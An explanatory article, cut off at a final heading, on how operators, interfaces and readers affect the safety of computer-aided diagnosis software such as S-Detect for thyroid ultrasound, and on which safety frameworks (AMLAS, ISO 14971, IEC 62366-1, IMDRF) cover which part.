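# Clinicians and the human-machine interface in computer-aided diagnosis: data collection, oversight and diagnostic safety

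## Where clinicians act in computer-aided diagnosis

Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) is the use of software to suggest what a medical finding is, for example whether a lump is benign or malignant. Radiologists have worked with such software for about 30 years, according to *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies. The software has no contact with the patient, so a person, the operator, collects the scan, photograph, signal or history that it analyses. A clinician, the reader, interprets the data and makes the diagnosis, with or without the software's output. In many clinics the operator and reader are the same person. Both work through a human-machine interface, which consists of the screens, prompts, controls and checks through which data go in and results come out. The patient's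 safety depends on how the operator, interface, software and reader perform as a combined system.

### A thyroid examination, step by step

Thyroid nodules are lumps in the gland at the front of the neck. Up to 67% of people have them, according to estimates cited in *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025). The vast majority are benign, so clinicians use ultrasound to pick out the few that need a biopsy, in which a thin needle draws out cells for the laboratory. S-Detect for Thyroid, a program that Samsung Medison builds into its ultrasound machines, is a convenient example because several hospitals have published how they use it. *Artificial intelligence in thyroid ultrasound*, a 2023 review, describes it as the first commercial deep-learning system for thyroid ultrasound.

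The examination begins with the scan. *Comparison of an AI-assisted system (S-detect) and sonographers of different experience levels* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a routine in which the patient lies flat with the head tilted slightly back, and the operator rests the probe on the skin without pressing. The operator sweeps the whole gland crosswise and lengthwise, then goes back to anything suspicious and notes its size, brightness, edges, calcium deposits and blood flow. The software cannot classify a nodule if the probe never crosses it or the operator passes over it.

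The operator also decides whether a patch of tissue is a nodule. This can be difficult because thyroiditis, an inflammation of the gland, leaves uneven areas that resemble nodules. Molnár, Kálmán and colleagues (2020), in *False-Positive Malignant Diagnosis of Nodule Mimicking Lesions by Computer-Aided Thyroid Nodule Analysis*, ran the S-Detect software on such areas. Their radiologist could record "no nodule", the lowest score on the five-point Korean scale of suspicion. The software treated the areas as nodules and gave them a median score of 5, the highest. Its simpler output offers only "possibly benign" and "possibly malignant", with no option for "no nodule".

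Next the operator freezes a frame. Zheng and colleagues looked for the plane that showed the nodule's largest diameter, and the section perpendicular to it, with the surrounding tissue in view. The software analyses only the chosen slice, so it can't detect a ragged edge or a cluster of calcium just outside it. Edström and colleagues point out that the choice of slice can change the result for the same nodule from benign to malignant, and they cite studies of the breast version of S-Detect in which two planes gave conflicting results in 11.6–18.1% of cases. *Ultrasonography-based radiomics and computer-aided diagnosis in thyroid nodule management* describes the precaution of analysing both planes and accepting the malignant result if they disagree. This catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms.

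The operator then places a box around the nodule, and the software draws an outline. In *A computer-aided diagnosing system in the evaluation of thyroid nodules*, the software offered several outlines and the radiologist drew one by hand when none was good enough, whereas Molnár and colleagues always kept the default. The software describes the shape, margin and orientation of whatever lies inside the outline, so if the outline includes neighbouring tissue, the software describes the wrong region.

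The software classifies the nodule only at this point, and its output is not enough for a clinical decision. Under the European scoring scheme, a clinician recommends biopsy for a nodule over 20 mm in category 3, over 15 mm in category 4 and over 10 mm in category 5. S-Detect does not separate mildly dark from markedly dark nodules, as Edström and colleagues note, so it cannot distinguish category 4 from category 5. A single crosswise frame also does not show the nodule's length. The clinician has to supply this missing information, along with the patient's history and earlier scans.

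Finally, the reader accepts the software's suggestion or overrides it. An override is any final decision that differs from the software's output, whether or not the decision is correct. No later step in the examination corrects a wrong choice. How much the reader can check depends on how the clinic divides the work. In Danish ear, nose and throat departments, the surgeon who makes the decision also holds the probe and can scan the neck again. A reader elsewhere who receives only stored frames is missing much the same information as the software.

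### Detection, diagnosis and triage

As these hospitals used it, S-Detect was a diagnostic aid (CADx), because a person had already found the nodule. Computer-aided detection (CADe) helps with that earlier step. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its guidance for manufacturers, describes CADe as software that directs attention to parts of an image that may reveal an abnormality. CADx goes further and assesses how likely disease is, or its type, severity or stage. The guidance gives the example of a program that does both, marking lung nodules on a CT scan and adding a probability of malignancy to each. The added probability changes the reader's task from working out what a marked spot is to agreeing or disagreeing with the program's assessment.

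Triage software changes the order in which clinicians read cases. FDA's *Product Classification* limits it to prioritising time-sensitive images and notifying clinicians, with no other information from the image analysis. A clinician still reads every case, so the risk is that an urgent scan goes unflagged and waits. *AAPM Task Group Report 273* (Hadjiiski, Cha and colleagues, 2022), written for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, distinguishes triage from "rule-out" software, which removes negative cases so that no physician reads them. The FDA's guidance on detection devices uses "computer-triage" broadly enough to include rule-out. Anyone buying a product sold as triage software should therefore ask whether a person will see the cases it does not flag.

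Programs also differ in how they reach an answer. In older CADe and CADx systems, developers specified by hand the features to measure, such as the shape, size or texture of a lesion. Deep-learning systems learn features from large sets of example images, using networks with millions of adjustable weights. S-Detect, a learned system, reports its findings in radiologists' terms, such as composition and margin, which the reader can compare with the image.

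The change matters to the operator because a learned feature may depend on a property of the machine or scanning protocol that nobody chose, whereas an engineer can usually state what will upset a hand-made measurement of roundness. Hadjiiski and colleagues use "acquisition shift" to mean a difference in equipment or protocol between the images that trained a system and those on which it is later tested. Unfamiliar input may not trigger a warning. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes how a usually reliable program, given such an input, can still predict a low risk of malignancy with high confidence.

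### Photographs, traces, records and histories

The same division of labour applies to other inputs, but the weak points differ. The person taking a skin photograph chooses which mole to show, the distance and the lighting, and the software cannot assess a mole outside the picture. An electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, depends on someone placing the electrodes correctly and on the patient keeping still. Swapping two leads can produce a clean trace of the wrong view of the heart, which is more misleading than a noisy trace.

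Software that draws on patient records uses test results and diagnosis codes that staff entered earlier for treatment or billing, not for the software. If no one ordered a test, the resulting gap also reflects a clinical judgement. A typed history depends on what the patient thinks is worth mentioning and on how the clinician or patient words it. If the interface allows further questions, the software may be able to recover some of what was left out, which it cannot do when it receives only a single frozen ultrasound frame.

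### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Four proportions describe how often a diagnostic program is right. The counts below come from an invented example in which a clinic scans 1,000 nodules, of which 50 are malignant.

| Software result | Malignant nodules | Benign nodules | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Possibly malignant | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Possibly benign | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

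Sensitivity is the share of malignant nodules that the software labels malignant, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of benign nodules that it labels benign, 760 of 950, or 80%. A reader looking at a single result needs to know how likely that result is to be correct. The positive predictive value is the chance that a "possibly malignant" nodule is malignant, 45 of 235, or 19%. The negative predictive value is the chance that a "possibly benign" nodule is benign, 760 of 765, or 99.3%. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 80.5%, but it can mislead because a program that labeled every nodule benign would score 95% and find no cancer.

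Predictive values depend on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If half the nodules were malignant, the same program would have a positive predictive value of 82% instead of 19%. *S-Detect Software vs. EU-TIRADS Classification* reports a similar value, 81.9%, in patients whom doctors had referred for thyroid removal. S-Detect's sensitivity was 89.4% and its specificity 80.6%, which together with that value imply that about half the nodules were cancers. A clinic that sees patients at their first scan, where cancer is less common, should not expect four in five of the program's positive results to be correct.

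Sensitivity and specificity change with the kind of case, though not with prevalence alone. *Diagnostic accuracy of S-Detect in distinguishing benign and malignant thyroid nodules*, a 2022 meta-analysis, reported a pooled specificity of 74% for the program. Zheng and colleagues found a specificity of 78.4% in a set of 115 nodules and 57.7% in a set of 200 that included the same 115. If the software's results for the shared nodules were the same in both counts, subtraction shows that it called 22 of the 27 benign nodules in the remaining 85 malignant. All the patients were awaiting biopsy or surgery, so even the benign nodules tended to look suspicious.

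### Why accuracy on expert images is a different quantity

The FDA asks manufacturers of detection devices to measure standalone performance, which it defines as performance "in the absence of any interaction with a clinician". This is a reasonable test of an algorithm, but when a specialist has collected the images by finding the nodule, choosing the plane and discarding blurred frames, the test leaves out the steps at which an ordinary operator is most likely to fail.

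Molnár and colleagues objected that earlier thyroid studies had used representative images of true nodules selected by specialists. They enrolled 200 patients and included findings that only resembled nodules. The software's specificity was 40.5%, compared with 88.1% for the radiologist, while sensitivity did not differ significantly (80% and 88.6%). The difference from earlier results may be partly due to the mix of patients, since many earlier studies drew on people awaiting surgery. The frames still came from a radiologist with over ten years of thyroid experience, so the study provides little evidence of how the software would perform on a novice's frames. When Edström and colleagues let novices scan, the software's accuracy on the same five patients ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator.

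Zheng and colleagues conclude that S-Detect surpasses junior sonographers, whose specificity on the 115 nodules was 52.9%. But a physician with more than eight years of ultrasound experience positioned the probe, froze the frame and checked the outline for the software. The study therefore compared junior doctors with an experienced doctor using software. It does not show how well a junior doctor would do with the same program, which a hospital short of specialists would want to know.

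A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how the parts combine. Suppose the software catches 90% of cancers on good frames and 60% on poor ones, and operators obtain good frames in 70% of cancer cases. Its sensitivity in use is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 81%. If a reader wrongly dismisses a tenth of the correct alarms and finds a fifth of the cancers the software missed, the combined system catches 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.19 × 0.2, or about 77%. A better reader, who dismisses no correct alarms and finds half of the missed cancers, raises this to 90.5%, although the software's advertised sensitivity is 90% in both cases.

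US rules address part of the clinician's role. For software that characterises lesions suspicious of cancer, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, the online text of the federal regulation, leaves diagnostic decisions to the clinical user. It requires manufacturers to test the device alone, show that it improves readers' performance, and warn of situations in which it may fail, such as poor image quality. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which covers detection devices, lists reasons why a reader's results may vary, including when the marks appear, how many there are and whether the user knows what the software looks for. Reader studies test how clinicians use the software's output, but if every reader works from the same stored images, they do not test how the operator acquires them. The FDA's guidance on submissions comes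 closer to testing this by suggesting, as one option, that manufacturers test a device on several acquisitions from the same patient.

### Two questions for the combined system

The safety of the combined system depends on whether the input is fit for use and whether the output is properly checked. These questions need separate answers, because a careful reader may be unable to make up for a bad frame, and readers can still be careless when the frame is perfect.

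The main threat to proper checking is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence or without looking for any. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, traces the idea to aviation research, and later experiments have found the effect among clinicians. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, who describe automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That definition covers two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion, such as ordering a biopsy because the software has labelled a patch of thyroiditis "possibly malignant". An omission error is failing to act because the software gave no prompt, such as passing over a nodule that a detection program did not mark. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*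 reports both kinds among people using prescribing alerts. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and some patients received drugs they did not need.

Readers can agree with the software without being biased. Brady and colleagues define automation bias more loosely, as favouring the decisions of AI systems over human ones, but a reader who examines the nodule and reaches the same conclusion as the software has checked its output. The patient's record will usually look the same if the reader accepts a correct answer without looking, but the difference matters when the software is wrong. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a related problem, automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable,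 they have several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over. Both the software and the reader can miss a poor frame under those conditions.

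## Choosing a safety lifecycle for clinician and software together

When neither the software nor the reader catches a poor frame, part of the cause usually lies in decisions made long before the examination. The manufacturer decided who would hold the probe, whether the program could reject an image, and whether to test readers with wrong suggestions from the software. A safety lifecycle puts such decisions in order, from a product's first concept to its withdrawal, so that a team finds hazards, controls them, tests the controls and monitors the product once clinicians are using it. Most available lifecycles were first designed for the software or the device and only later extended to cover people, so a team usually has to combine several.

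### One lifecycle for the interface and the software

*Toward Safe Human Machine Interface and Computer-Aided Diagnostic Systems* (Hagiwara, Espinoza and colleagues, 2023), a conference paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems IKS in Germany, proposes a safety framework with one life cycle for both the human-machine interface and the computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) system. It also proposes adding an interface component to improve data acquisition. Both proposals respond to the difficulty of validation. A manufacturer has to verify a CADx system before clinicians use it, but it is hard to ensure that the system produces no false negatives while also limiting false positives. The abstract does not list the stages of the life cycle or report a trial with operators, so it supports the idea but does not give a team a procedure to follow.

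The idea is good because better input can reduce both kinds of error. If a manufacturer only lowers the threshold at which its program calls a nodule malignant, the program misses fewer cancers but raises more false alarms. A clearer frame in the right plane may let the same program classify more malignant and more benign nodules correctly. The manufacturer still needs a target figure it can test and a reason to think it acceptable. "No false negatives" is unworkable as a target because the only sure way to meet it is to call every nodule malignant. The abstract also covers only the software's input, and a better interface for the operator doesn't solve the separate problem of how a reader checks the output.

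### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a much more detailed process for the machine-learning part of a system. The guidance, from the University of York, is meant for any safety-critical field and takes several of its examples from medicine. The process produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers often draw this argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it, evidence at the bottom, and assumptions alongside, where a critic can see them.

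AMLAS has six stages. Teams go through them more than once, because a late test failure may send them back to the data or even the requirements.

| Stage | What the team starts with | What the team produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its environment and the machine-learning component | Safety requirements for the component |
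| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model; results of validating them |
| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification data; a log of how the team made them; validation results |
| 4. Learning | The model's requirements; development and internal test data | The model; internal test results; a development log |
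| 5. Verification | The model and its requirements; verification data | Verification results; a log of the methods |
| 6. Deployment | The model; the system's safety requirements; descriptions of the system and environment; realistic scenarios of use | A log of erroneous behaviour; results of testing the integrated system |

Each stage also yields a piece of the safety argument, and Hawkins and colleagues supply a template for each piece.

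The scoping argument claims that the component meets its safety requirements in the environment the team has described. It rests on an open assumption that these requirements are the right ones, and the proof of that belongs in a safety case for the whole system. When deciding how much to demand of the component, the team should consider whether a person, such as a clinician, will oversee it or take over when it fails, along with problems such as automation bias. For a cancer-screening system, the team must record the patient's route through care (the clinical pathway) and how closely an independent clinician examines the output. For S-Detect, the description would have to state whether the person reading the result can scan the neck again.

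In the second stage, the team turns these requirements into measurable requirements for the model. These must cover performance, such as true-positive and false-positive rates, and robustness, which is how well the model handles inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. For cancer screening, Hawkins and colleagues expect the rates to reflect what human experts achieve and how much checking takes place. The team must then argue that the measurable requirements preserve the intention of the original ones and that the model meets them. The first of these claims is easy to neglect. For example, "the system shall not lead a clinician to leave a cancer untreated" may become "sensitivity shall be at least 90% on the test set", which leaves out the clinician.

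In the data argument, developers claim that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for the purpose. In one of the examples, a team collects medical images away from the hospital, with non-medical staff running the machine. The images count as relevant only if the team can argue that neither the setting nor the staff's experience affects them. This would be hard to argue for thyroid ultrasound, given how much the software's accuracy varied between the novices whom Edström and colleagues tested. A manufacturer has the same problem if it trains a program on specialists' frames and sells it to clinics staffed by novices.

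Readers also affect the data, because they label the images. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three retinal specialists labelled images, first by majority vote and then by discussing their disagreements until they resolved them. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the second set of labels.

The learning argument is the case that the team developed the model properly. The evidence for it should show that the model meets the requirements on internal test data and that the team chose a suitable type of model, settings and process. At this stage the team also makes trade-offs between errors, some of which are more serious than others. In a retinal referral system that Hawkins and colleagues use as an example, the model classed urgent cases as routine 13 times and one specialist did so 20 times. Results varied among the eight specialists who took that test, so a claim that software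 is "as good as a clinician" should specify which clinicians.

For verification, people who did not build the model try to make it fail, using data the developers have never seen. Each requirement needs at least one test or mathematical proof, and the argument includes the claim that the model meets it. Some properties can only be tested with people. The retinal system maps the eye's tissues as a step towards its diagnosis, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest showing clinicians the map without the diagnosis to find out whether they can interpret it. For thyroid software, testers might show readers the outline it drew, without its verdict, and count how many notice when the outline includes neighbouring tissue.

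In the deployment argument, the team claims that the requirements still hold after it connects the model to the rest of the system, and that they continue to hold in use. The team predicts what bad inputs and outputs will occur, designs a response to each, and monitors the assumptions the earlier stages relied on. The example here is a self-driving car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight, so the car returns control to the driver when the light fades. An ultrasound program could similarly refuse a frame that cuts off the edge of a nodule and ask the operator to scan again. Hawkins and colleagues also mention shadow deployment, in which the new system runs in the real setting while clinicians keep relying on an established one. This tests the input well, but it can't show how readers would respond to the new output if they never see it.

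AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, so the safety requirements for the whole system, including how much risk is acceptable, have to come from elsewhere. AMLAS is also aimed mainly at models that developers train once on labelled examples, so it suits most image classifiers better than software that keeps learning in use.

### How operators and readers set the target for the model

A short calculation shows why the team needs to settle the human part before it sets requirements for the model. Let s be the share of cancers that the software flags in ordinary use, d the share of those correct flags that the reader dismisses, and r the share of the software's missed cancers that the reader finds anyway. Then

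sensitivity of the combined system = s × (1 − d) + (1 − s) × r

If the combined system has to reach a target T, the software needs

s ≥ (T − r) ÷ (1 − d − r)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers and software together must detect 90% of cancers, and that readers dismiss 5% of the software's correct flags and find half of the cancers it misses. The software must then flag 88.9% of cancers. If readers come to rely on the software and find only a fifth of what it misses, it must flag 93.3%. A product that met its target at release can therefore fall below it later, even if the software doesn't change.

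The operator's share can be even larger. In the earlier example, the software caught 60% of cancers on poor frames, and operators obtained good frames in 70% of cancer cases. To flag 88.9% of cancers overall, the software would need a sensitivity of 101% on good frames, which is impossible. If operators obtained good frames in 90% of cancer cases, the required sensitivity would fall to 92.1%, which is demanding but possible. At 70%, improving the model's performance on good frames cannot meet the target unless scanning also improves. The calculation also rests on a generous assumption about readers, that they find cancers the software missed as often on poor frames as on good ones.

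### What the NHS supplement adds

*Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, an NHS document last edited in February 2023, adapts AMLAS to healthcare. It describes a clinical pathway as a combination of technology, healthcare professionals and information, and directs manufacturers to look for hazards in all three before beginning the first stage. The methods it lists include guide-word analysis, in which a team applies prompts such as "omission" or "late" to each step of the work.

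It also suggests where clinicians should take part. They would describe the pathway, help set requirements such as how far the software must explain its output, judge whether the data make clinical sense, and assess the system once it is in use. The list omits model learning and verification. A manufacturer would do well to add verification, because that stage of AMLAS includes the test of whether clinicians can interpret the output.

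The supplement mentions automation bias in only one sentence, which lists it with situational awareness and human-machine teaming (how people and software share a task) as human factors for which manufacturers should set safety requirements. It gives no method of measuring automation bias and no acceptable level, so a team has to write the requirement itself. The team might require, for example, that readers reject at least 80% of the wrong "possibly benign" results that testers have deliberately placed among correct ones. It would need to justify that figure, and the calculation above is one way to do so.

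The supplement is more specific about what happens after purchase. The manufacturer and the hospital should agree who integrates the software, who monitors it and who manages changes. If a manufacturer claims that it can integrate and monitor the product without the hospital's help, the hospital should seek clear evidence. This is sensible because the hospital knows things that the manufacturer can't see, such as a change of scanning staff. The supplement also cautions that a high overall score may hide poor performance on rare conditions, and that old records from the intended pathway can still be biased.

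### Risk management under ISO 14971

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The manufacturer identifies hazards and hazardous situations, estimates and evaluates the risks, introduces controls, judges whether the overall remaining risk is acceptable, and continues to check the controls after the product is on sale. If thyroid software labels inflamed tissue "possibly malignant", harm follows only if a clinician accepts the label and orders a needless biopsy. Because the probability of harm also depends on the clinician, the manufacturer can't estimate it from the model's error rate alone.

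A new companion document, ISO/TS 24971-2, applies the standard to machine learning without adding requirements or a separate process. National bodies voted on the final draft between February and May. In that draft, ISO (2026) recommends that the risk-management team include people trained in usability engineering and people who know the clinical workflow, as well as specialists in machine learning and software. It also advises manufacturers to set acceptance criteria for the device at the start, so that test results don't influence the criteria.

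NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review from July, reports that ISO published the document in June. NSF found the document's 15-row table of hazards the most useful part. Each row traces how a hazard, such as overtrust, could lead to harm and lists possible controls. NSF also praises how the document covers the period after release. The document distinguishes occasional retraining from continuous learning, and manufacturers are expected to plan what will trigger retraining and when to return to an earlier version.

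NSF mainly criticizes the document for listing what manufacturers should worry about but rarely explaining how much to worry or how to measure the problem. The document mentions sample sizes, label reliability and thresholds for detecting drift but doesn't develop any of them. Overtrust seems to pose the same problem. A manufacturer can copy the hazard into its risk file, list "user training" as the control, and still not know how often trained readers accept wrong answers.

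The specification excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, so software that takes a patient's history in free conversation will often fall outside it. NSF considers the boundary unclear, because a manufacturer can use a language model as an ordinary classifier with a fixed set of outputs. Such a manufacturer has to decide whether the specification covers its device and justify that decision. The underlying standard, ISO 14971, still applies to the device.

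### Usability engineering under IEC 62366-1

Usability engineering deals most directly with the screens, prompts and controls. IEC's *Medical devices — Part 1* (2015), usually known as IEC 62366-1, gives manufacturers a process for analysing, specifying, developing and evaluating usability as it relates to safety. It covers both correct use and use errors, in which the way someone uses the device leads to an unintended result. The standard was amended in 2020 and confirmed in 2021.

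For a CADx product, the manufacturer should analyse at least two user roles, the operator and the reader, even when one person fills both. The operator might freeze the wrong plane, draw the box too wide or keep a poor default outline. The reader might miss a warning, mistake a score for a probability, or sign off the result without looking at the image. If the usability tests involve only experienced radiologists at a desk, the operator's errors will not show up.

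It is less clear whether the reader's judgement counts as "use". IEC's *Medical devices* (2014), an amended version of the 2007 edition since replaced by the present standard, excluded clinical decision-making about the use of a device. That made sense for an infusion pump, where the doctor chooses the dose and the nurse enters it, but a CADx display exists to influence the decision. Whatever a standard includes, a buyer should ask whether the manufacturer tested the reader's final diagnosis or only whether the reader understood the screen.

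A planned document on exactly this subject, IEC TS 62366-3, would explain how to apply usability engineering to devices that use AI. BSI's *Medical devices*, the British standards body's notice of the proposal, describes it as guidance with practical recommendations for finding, evaluating and reducing use-related risks. It will contain no requirements and is not intended for regulatory use. DIN's *Medical devices*, the German listing, shows it as a committee draft, an early version on which national experts comment, and IEC's *Medical devices* dates that stage to 25 September 2026. Manufacturers cannot yet rely on it, and a supplier who claims compliance in October 2026 is referring to an unfinished document.

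### The IMDRF draft

IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), also called N93, covers the longest part of a product's life. IMDRF, a forum of medical device regulators from several countries, issued it as a draft on 7 April 2026. The draft is neither regulation nor official guidance. Its eight steps are planning and design, data collection, model building, verification and validation, deployment, monitoring, real-world performance evaluation, and withdrawal ("sunsetting").

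The draft is more thorough than AMLAS about how clinicians can go wrong. Besides automation bias, it lists dismissing good advice, workflow disruption, verification fatigue, too many alerts, and the gradual loss of clinical knowledge. IMDRF adds that such risks may develop over time and may not show up in testing or early use. A single reader study before release is therefore weak evidence about how the same readers will behave a year later.

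Human oversight applies at every step. IMDRF expects manufacturers to consider whether users can interpret the output, override or reverse a recommendation, and interrupt the automation, and to test this with representative users. Clinicians must be able to override the software, but those who never doubt its results will have no reason to do so.

On the input side, IMDRF wants data to represent the product's intended equipment, settings and sites, as well as its patients. It addresses responsibility for input data only for models that continue to learn after release. For those models, the manufacturer is primarily responsible, though users and hospitals may take part in practice. For a fixed model, such as most ultrasound classifiers, the manufacturer would still have to agree with users and hospitals on who is responsible.

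Real-world evaluation can lead back to planning and then directly to a new round of validation, without retraining the model. For example, if a clinic finds that novices often submit unsuitable frames, the right response may be to clarify the instructions or narrow the list of permitted users. The manufacturer would then need to test whether the change works.

### Which framework covers which part

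The table compares the frameworks by how much help each gives with the five things a team has to make safe.

| Framework | Operator | Interface | Model | Reader | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagiwara and colleagues | Yes, through better data acquisition | Yes, the main proposal | Shares one life cycle with the interface | Not in the abstract | Not in the abstract |
| AMLAS | Indirectly, as a condition on the data | As part of the surrounding system | Yes, in detail | As an assumption behind the requirements | Monitors inputs, outputs and assumptions |
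| NHS supplement | As part of the clinical pathway | Little | Adds to AMLAS on bias and drift | Names automation bias, gives no method | Divides duties between manufacturer and hospital |
| ISO 14971 with ISO/TS 24971-2 | Through hazards in use and in data | As a place for risk controls | Yes, except language models and generative AI | Lists overtrust as a hazard | Yes, including retraining |
| IEC 62366-1 | Yes, as a user | Yes, in detail | No | As a user; check how far tests follow the decision | Not its main purpose |
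| IMDRF draft | Through data from representative equipment and sites | Overrides and user testing | Yes | Lists several risks | Yes, through to withdrawal |

A manufacturer starting a new product can use ISO 14971 as the frame and fit the rest into it. The hazards identified under ISO 14971 become the system safety requirements that AMLAS starts from. IEC 62366-1 covers the work on screens and use errors, which is done separately for operators and readers, and ISO/TS 24971-2 helps the team find hazards peculiar to machine learning. The IMDRF draft can be used to check that the plan extends past release. Hagiwara and colleagues add a principle worth following from the start, which is to design the acquisition interface along with the model. Teams often leave the interface until the model is finished, and by then they have already collected the training data without it.

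These documents overlap, so the team should maintain a single list of hazards and add to it as they apply each framework. If the usability engineers record "operator crops the nodule" in one file and the machine-learning team records "incomplete lesion" in another, each group may assume that the other has dealt with the problem. Legal duties, such as those under the EU AI Act and the FDA's rules, apply in addition to these documents.

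A hospital that buys a finished product needs a different combination. It cannot repeat the training, and most hospitals have no staff who could check an AMLAS argument line by line. It can ask the manufacturer for the safety case, a summary of the risk file and the usability results. It can then compare the assumptions in these documents with its own clinic, such as who held the probe in the tests, which machine they used and what the readers saw. It can use the NHS supplement to record who will monitor the product and who may change it. According to a 2022 review of AMLAS, two NHS standards in England, DCB0129 and DCB0160, already require a clinical safety case. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to organisations that put the system into use, so the hospital can record its part under DCB0160.

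If the hospital's operators are less experienced than those in the manufacturer's tests, the manufacturer's evidence does not apply to them, however good it is. The hospital should then run its own trial before anyone relies on the software's output.

### Have these frameworks made patients safer?

*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a test of AMLAS on a diagnostic product. The researchers held three one-hour online workshops with each of two manufacturers. One makes a program that acts as a second reader of mammograms in a screening service where two people normally read every image. The other makes a program that predicts which patients are likely to need unplanned hospital care.

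Both manufacturers agreed with assessing the whole system first and were already producing much of the material that AMLAS calls for. But neither explicitly derived the model's safety requirements from those of the whole system. They judged safety largely by performance figures, reasoning that a more accurate model is safer. The mammography company did recognise that safety involves more than accuracy once the software enters a clinic, and pointed to how it deployed its software. It kept unsuitable images out of the program, and at each new site it ran the current model and recalibrated it where necessary. These are sound precautions for the input, and the company had adopted them without AMLAS.

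Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS is clearly useful for healthcare and recommended guidance of the kind that became the NHS supplement. Their evidence shows only that two companies could relate their existing work to the method, and that this work had one important gap. Neither company developed a whole product under AMLAS during the study, and the workshops could not establish whether patients came to less harm. The review also isn't independent, because Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both it and AMLAS, and three of its six authors worked for Kheiron Medical Technologies or Health Navigator, which appear to be the two manufacturers under review. The second manufacturer also objected that engineers who want to release models may see safety work as a distraction from their main job.

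The other frameworks are no easier to judge by results. ISO 14971 has been used in medical devices for so long that it is difficult to find similar products made without it for comparison. ISO/TS 24971-2 is four months old, and the IMDRF framework and the AI part of the usability series were issued as drafts this year, so it is too early to look for their effect on patients.

Small numbers would make even a good study difficult. In the invented clinic described earlier, the software missed 5 of the 50 cancers among 1,000 nodules. If a better lifecycle halved that, the clinic would miss two or three instead, a difference that chance alone often produces. Clinicians also do not biopsy most nodules that look benign, so some of the misses would come to light only years later. A study would therefore need many clinics and long follow-up. Until someone does one, the case for these frameworks rests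 on the plausible view that people control hazards better when they have looked for them. That is a reasonable basis for using them, but a certificate of compliance should reassure a hospital less than results from its own operators and readers.

### The top of a safety case for thyroid ultrasound

The main claim could read as follows:

> In this clinic, readers' biopsy decisions with the software miss no more cancers and lead to no more unnecessary biopsies than their decisions did without it.

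The claim must state its context: the ultrasound machine and software version, the operators' training, the kind of patients, and the clinic's scoring scheme. A program that is acceptable for patients referred by a specialist may not be acceptable at a first scan. Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparison with current practice as one way to decide how much risk to accept. This suits a hospital because it can measure its current practice, but it is less suitable where that practice is poor.

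The main claim depends partly on an argument about the model, and the manufacturer can use AMLAS to build that argument. The main claim also depends on two other claims, which AMLAS leaves largely to others.

> **Input:** When this clinic's own operators scan, the software receives a suitable frame of a real nodule, or it gives no diagnosis.

To support this, the clinic could have operators with different levels of experience scan the same patients, then have a specialist judge the frames without knowing who scanned whom. It should count the unsuitable frames and how many of them the interface stopped. The version of S-Detect that Molnár and colleagues tested treated inflamed tissue as a nodule, which is published evidence against the claim for that version. With that version, the clinic would have to add a control outside the software, such as a rule that an experienced operator confirms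 the nodule before anyone runs the analysis. It would then need evidence that people follow the rule when the clinic is busy.

> **Oversight:** Readers reject wrong suggestions often enough to meet the main claim, and continue to do so after months of use.

Evidence for this claim would come from tests that deliberately insert wrong results, both false alarms and false reassurance, and from comparing readers' overrides with later biopsy results. The clinic should repeat the tests, because a reader who was careful in the first week may be less careful by the sixth month. An override button in the software is not evidence for the claim, and neither is a policy that the doctor has the final word.

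The safety case also has to address how the two claims are connected. Suppose that one cancer in ten produces a misleading frame on which the software wrongly answers "possibly benign", and that readers tested on good images miss one wrong answer in ten. Multiplying the two rates suggests that the clinic will miss one cancer in a hundred this way. That estimate holds only if readers catch errors as often on misleading frames as on clear ones. A reader who sees only the misleading frame may agree with the software nearly every time, and the clinic could then miss close to one cancer in ten. The clinic can justify the lower figure if readers can pick up the probe and look again, or call the patient back, and if the records show that they do.

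## Finding the hazards in what clinicians feed the system

A safety case can cover only hazards that someone has thought of. Because Molnár and colleagues chose to scan patients with inflamed tissue, they discovered that S-Detect treats it as a nodule. A clinic that never asked "what if this isn't a nodule?" would have had no reason to test for this. Guide-word analysis is a systematic way to ask such questions, so that finding hazards depends less on luck.

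### Guide-word analysis, step by step

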